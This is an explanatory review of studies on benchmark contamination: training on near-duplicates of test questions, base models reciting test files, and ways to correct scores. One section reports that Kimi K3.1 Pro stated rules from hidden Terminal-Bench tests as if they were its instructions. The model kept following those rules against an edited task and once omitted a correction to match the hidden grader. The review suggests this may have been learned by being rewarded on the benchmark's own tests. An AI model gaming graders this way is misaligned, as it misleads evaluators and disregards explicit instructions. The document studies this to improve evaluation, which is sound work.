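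TrueDetective is an imperfect control, however, because Olmo scored near chance on it before and after practice. The test may be too hard to show a moderate improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge is an even looser match for ZebraLogic, since school science has little to do with logic grids. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their flat control scores are only weak evidence that the skill didn't transfer.

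On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised the score, rewordings hardly helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by more than eight points. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. Olmo had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, so many questions in the "other half" weren't new to it.

On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied questions, while varied duplicates also seemed to help with the other half. That 7.2-point gain is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is more convincing, at about twice its standard error.

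That HumanEval gain is the clearest exception to the pattern of narrow improvement. It may have come from the way Claude wrote the practice data. The prompt asked for several different solutions to every task, with an explanatory comment above each line. The result must have closely resembled the generated Python lessons that Microsoft used for phi-1, and similar exercises also helped phi-1 with new problems.

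Neither study reports loss on web text, but the MuSR experiment probably changed Olmo's loss little while raising its MuSR score by more than 20 points. Olmo's scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, BoolQ and both ARC sets changed by less than 1.5 points, and the fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Only a direct measurement could rule out a large change in loss.

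### A smaller dose among ordinary data

Duplicates make up only a small part of real training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to imitate a realistic proportion. They had found that among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP task, 40% were duplicates of it. This implies that about 0.04% of all the texts duplicated any given task.

In one experiment, researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with close variants of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. They fine-tuned three base models on this mixture, on a clean version, and on a version with exact copies. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

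| Model | Half tested | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Practised | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Practised | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Other | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Practised | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Other | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On mysteries they hadn't practised, the models trained with semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained on clean data. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier draft of the same paper, reports a gain of 13 to 19 points in its abstract. That range roughly matches the improvement over the models before any fine-tuning, which includes the benefit of the ordinary examples, so the comparison with clean data better measures what the duplicates added.

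The Qwen results are more convincing than Olmo's. After five passes, the duplicates had given Olmo no gain on the other half. Its later lead arose partly because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

Each mystery has two suspects, so random guessing would score about 50%. All three base models started between 50% and 56%, little or no better than chance. As with MMLU's letters, some of the gain may have come from learning how to approach an unfamiliar kind of question.

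The share of duplicates in the training data was also less realistic than it sounds. Four per question in 10,000 examples may be realistic for MBPP, whose tasks are common beginner's exercises. But MuSR had no natural duplicates, and the researchers typically found only a few for a CodeForces problem in a search of about 350 million texts. Duplicating 125 MuSR mysteries at once also made one kind of puzzle 5% of the data, and the models went through the data ten times. The experiment fairly represents a developer adding a small MuSR-style dataset to fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about duplicates that end up in web text by accident.

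Spiesberger and colleagues argue that as training collections grow, they contain more material equivalent to test questions, and that benchmark scores rise partly for this reason. Their experiments make this plausible but don't show how much of any released model's score it explains. The researchers also warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models' abilities.

### Does a gain on held-out questions count as learning?

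The standard way to check whether a machine-learning model has learned is to train it on some examples and test it on others from the same source. By that standard, the models learned to solve MuSR mysteries, because practising on similar ones made them better at mysteries they hadn't seen. This is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mean by training on the test task, which they say "is not a malpractice".

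Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement "shallow generalization" because it extends to equivalent questions and other questions from the same benchmark, but usually no further. They object to what people infer from the score. Developers report results on MuSR, which includes computer-generated murder mysteries, as evidence that a model can reason through a long text, and a gain that disappears on other long texts doesn't support that claim.

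The main question is therefore how far the gain extends, and the evidence that it is "shallow" is weaker than that word suggests. The MuSR control was too hard for Olmo, and Qwen3 improved modestly on it after training with duplicates. On MBPP, where the control was a close match and the model scored well above zero, the skill appeared to transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside each benchmark, a control from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance.

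They also consider a more basic objection, that generalisation to unfamiliar tasks may matter less than it used to. If developers can train a model on every common task, it could be very useful even if it only handles variations on those tasks. The researchers accept this as a reasonable aim, but say that developers should state it openly, and that even perfect performance on familiar kinds of task may not amount to an ability to handle new ones. The objection is strongest for a benchmark like MBPP, because people ask language models for short Python functions that thousands of others have written before.

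## Model releases of late 2026: benchmark-directed training and leaked test questions

Training on imitations of a benchmark should leave different traces from training on its actual questions. A model trained on imitations may do well on familiar tasks but worse on altered versions of them. A model trained on the actual questions may also be able to reproduce parts of the test that were not included in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which uses "benchleaking" to mean test-set contamination, looked for both traces in recent models.

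### Familiar coding tasks with small changes

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, a test for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. They took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changed either the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They also updated the reference solutions and automatic tests. Many agents scored much lower on the changed tasks.

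According to Geeky Gadgets' *DeepSWE AI Coding Model Benchmark Finally Solves AI Training Data Contamination*, DeepSWE's developers wrote original tasks for 91 open-source code repositories so that the tasks couldn't have been in the models' training data. That protection applies only to models trained before DeepSWE came out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models:

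| Tasks | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Modified | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each model attempted the original tasks four times and the modified ones twice, which gives each drop a standard error of roughly four points. The drops are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

But the modified tasks may be harder than the originals. The MaxxBench rerun has no check for this, whereas GSM1k used human solvers and the Inflation Score uses a comparison with an unprepared model. Both models kept about four-fifths of their original scores, which we'd expect if the changes made the tasks harder for everyone, or if both developers had trained on similar data.

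A model that did equally well on both versions would help separate these explanations. The rerun includes no such model, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives no scores for one from the original study. The drops are consistent with benchmark-directed training but don't establish it. Whatever the cause, overlooking a small change in the requirements is still a fault in a coding agent.

### Rules that appear only in hidden tests

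Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also showed signs of having learned the content of a test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. This benchmark gives agents tasks to do on a computer's command line, then grades the results with tests the agents can't see. In a report for R40 Research that has not been peer reviewed, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. It did so in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

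They then edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, and K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. This is hard to explain as intelligent guessing, since a model that was guessing should follow an explicit instruction instead.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated this study too, with one attempt per task. In the second setting below, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that the model would list the instructions it had received.

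| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

One task is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. The task doesn't mention vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four that the hidden tests check. Harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice, so this could have been a good guess. K3.1 Pro's response to a task about beta activity in food is more suspicious. Its reasoning gave a physical reason for an extra correction, but it left the correction out, citing a prohibition that wasn't in its instructions. The resulting answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

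Another language model identified these cases, so some may be errors. Kimi K3's six cases suggest that asking for a list also encourages guessing. But the same judge assessed both models, and the difference between them is large.

The comparison also suggests that K3.1 Pro learned the rules after K3 was trained. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot describes much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the tasks included Terminal-Bench's and its tests decided the reward, K3.1 Pro could have learned the rules without ever reading the tests. Alternatively, the training versions of the tasks might have stated the rules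 openly, which would explain why the model treated them as instructions. Neither study shows which happened, if either did.

Questions from coding benchmarks had leaked into training data before. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave such leakage as one reason for abandoning a widely used software engineering test, along with flaws in the test itself.

### Base models that recite other test questions

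The strongest evidence of leaked questions comes from base models. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a new question, and stop it after it answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* instead let the models keep writing. A base model will normally continue with more questions and answers in the same format, and an uncontaminated one has to invent them.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, often continued with the benchmark's own questions. After solving one HumanEval problem, it wrote the next four in order with the official solutions, reproducing the misspelling "examble" from the first. On OpenBookQA, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote in one run matched real test questions completely.

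This is better evidence than a low loss on the test questions, which might only mean that the questions are easy to predict. It also avoids a weakness of tests that ask a model to complete half a question, because the prompt contains no part of the question that the model recites.

The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks, including models from DeepSeek, Tencent (Hy3) and Xiaomi (MiMo). They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the correct answer. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the official solution, and a different working program didn't count.

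| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K recited | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU recited | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HellaSwag recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
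| Average with recited questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

A match isn't always evidence of a leak. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word, so a model shown one sentence can often produce the other. This is why all four models "recited" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande. Those questions still count as wrong in the adjusted averages, which accounts for about a third of the small drops in DeepSeek's and Hy3's scores.

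A model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, so a result of 0% doesn't prove that a benchmark is absent from the training data. Recitation also doesn't show that a developer added the test on purpose, because copies of popular benchmarks are all over the web and a weak filter could have let them through. The order of the recited questions, however, suggests that the training data contained whole test files, not just scattered quotations.

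### Why the adjusted score is a lower bound

The adjusted score, which the researchers call the Anti-Hack score, gives a model no credit for any question it recited, even if it could have solved the question without having seen it. Suppose that a share ℓ of the questions leaked, that the model gets a share u of the others right, and that it would have got a share a of the leaked ones right without the leak. Then

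clean score = (1 − ℓ)u + ℓa

adjusted score = (1 − ℓ)u.

Since a can't be negative, the adjusted score can't be higher than the clean score, but it can be much lower. ERNIE recited 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems and solved the other six, so its adjusted score is 6 ÷ 164, or 3.7%, while its clean score could be anywhere from 3.7% to 100%.

The bound holds only if the score on the remaining questions is genuine. If some of those questions had also leaked without the model reciting them, u is too high and the adjusted score could still overstate the model's ability. The adjusted score also depends heavily on the matching rule, as HumanEval+ shows. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, but more thorough tests and different official solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions, but reproduced both the question and the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%, so its adjusted score there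 is still 78.7%. If reproducing the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks falls to 60.9.

The published percentages also make it possible to compare ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it recited with its accuracy on the rest:

| Benchmark | Recited questions | Other questions | Scores of the other three models on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 76% | 50% | 48% to 51% |
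| GSM8K | 92% | 87% | 72% to 85% |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 88% to 96% |

The leak seems to have helped most on GPQA, the hardest of the three. On the GPQA questions it didn't recite, ERNIE did about as well as its rivals. On GSM8K and OpenBookQA, it did slightly better than any of them even on questions it didn't recite, so recall may have added little to those scores. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and some of the questions ERNIE didn't recite may have leaked too. But it suggests that ERNIE fell from first place to last mostly because it was given no credit for so many questions, so we can't conclude that it is the weakest of the four models.

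### How many copies it takes

Audits of finished models can't show how often a model saw each question. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* controlled the number of exposures by training models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. One copy contains about 1.4 million tokens, about 0.02% of the largest model's training text.

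Loss on the test solutions fell with far fewer copies than it took to raise the score. With one copy, almost every model reached a lower loss than 3.59 nats per token, the estimated floor for clean training. With 316 copies, the estimated floor was 0.035. The share of problems solved hardly changed with up to ten copies, then rose sharply at around 100 (about 2% of the largest model's training text).

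The result shows that loss on a benchmark's own text is a sensitive sign of contamination, and that a few copies of the benchmark in the training data can lower this loss without raising the score. The idea that one copy lowers loss more than unlimited compute would shouldn't be taken literally, because the loss floor is extrapolated from a few very small models.

They then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. The 344-million-parameter models solved at most 0.04% of either kind, however many copies they had trained on. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised exact text and learned no mathematics. But models this small could hardly solve any MATH problems anyway, so a benefit to reasoning would have been hard to detect.

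Memorised solutions were also fragile. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, cut the score of heavily contaminated models by a factor of 40. For example, if a model gives each token of a memorised 100-token solution a probability of 97%, it reproduces the solution perfectly at temperature 0 because it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, the probability of reproducing it perfectly is only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

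### How models forget test questions

Later training can weaken this memorisation. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training set, loss on the test solutions fell for models that had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and rose for those trained on more. Fine-tuning on similar problems seems to have overwritten some of the memorised solutions in the models trained on more copies. Giving every model the same training on similar problems before testing, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do, might therefore remove part of a contaminated model's advantage as well as differences in familiarity with the format.

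Training on enough new text can make a model forget leaked test questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and showed them some test questions as many as 144 times. Even minor contamination raised scores when models were trained on the Chinchilla amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, but models trained on more than five times that amount could forget questions they had seen 144 times.

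Many modern models train on far more text than that. Bordt and colleagues also found that models forget training data faster than expected from weight decay, the routine shrinking of parameters during training. They estimate from this that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the data from the start of its training.

A few test questions that a web crawl picked up by accident early in training may therefore do little harm. But ERNIE recited test questions, so either they appeared very often in its training data, or they appeared late enough in training to be retained, or the model is large enough to retain more than the models in these experiments.

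### Correcting scores with planted questions

Developers could measure such memorisation directly by deliberately contaminating their own training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (May 2026) proposes inserting a few test questions a known number of times. Developers can then compare the model's token probabilities on questions it has seen with those on questions it hasn't, and use the difference to estimate, for each other question i, the probability mᵢ that the model has memorised it.

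One correction gives questions less weight as mᵢ rises. A better one also estimates cᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without a leak, using another language model to judge the question's difficulty. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question then counts as

mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly, has probably memorised it (m = 0.9), and would have had a 40% chance of answering correctly without the leak. The question counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. An ordinary score would count a recited question as 1, and the adjusted score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* would count it as 0.

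The researchers tested this on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether test questions had been added to their training data. They used the clean model's score as the true score for each pair. In these simulated tests, 30% of the MMLU questions had leaked. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points.

| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | 64 or 256 copies, hard questions only |
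|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 29.2 |
| Less weight for memorised questions | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 22.3 |
| Both estimates combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 15.4 |

About ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the estimate of memorisation, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked nearly as well. Estimating difficulty took several hundred questions. The method worked poorly when the leaked questions were unusually hard, because the remaining ones were too easy to represent the whole test. The simulations covered only exact copies, so the method's accuracy for reworded questions is unknown. It also requires the developer's cooperation before training begins, so it cannot be used to audit ERNIE or Kimi now.

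### Comparing each question with new wordings

An outsider can instead ask the same question in several ways. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, wrote two new versions of each benchmark question, keeping its facts, numbers and answer. For each question, they calculated

D = result on the public wording − average result on the new wordings,

where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model gets the public version right and only one of the new ones, D is 0.5. A positive average could mean that the model remembers the public wording, or that the new versions are less clear. To estimate the second effect, they applied the same procedure to private questions that no model could have seen.

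An audit of five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge found no advantage that pointed to leaked questions. The results weren't very precise, and only four of the ten comparisons could rule out an advantage much larger than five points. The formal rule for declaring contamination is also very cautious, and caught a simulated ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

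Opoku and Banahene found a more basic problem when they fine-tuned four models on leaked GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on wordings the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these gains, about 6 points, so it misses an estimated 76% of the leak's effect (uncertainty interval 50% to 113%).

This seems to conflict with the MATH experiments, in which memorisation didn't help on reworded problems. The results probably differ because the models in the MATH experiments were tiny and knew almost no mathematics, so they couldn't use what they had memorised once the wording changed. A model that can already follow a word problem may recognise one it has seen, even when it is reworded, and recall the answer or the method. For such models, similar scores on the old and new wordings are weak evidence that the questions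 didn't leak.
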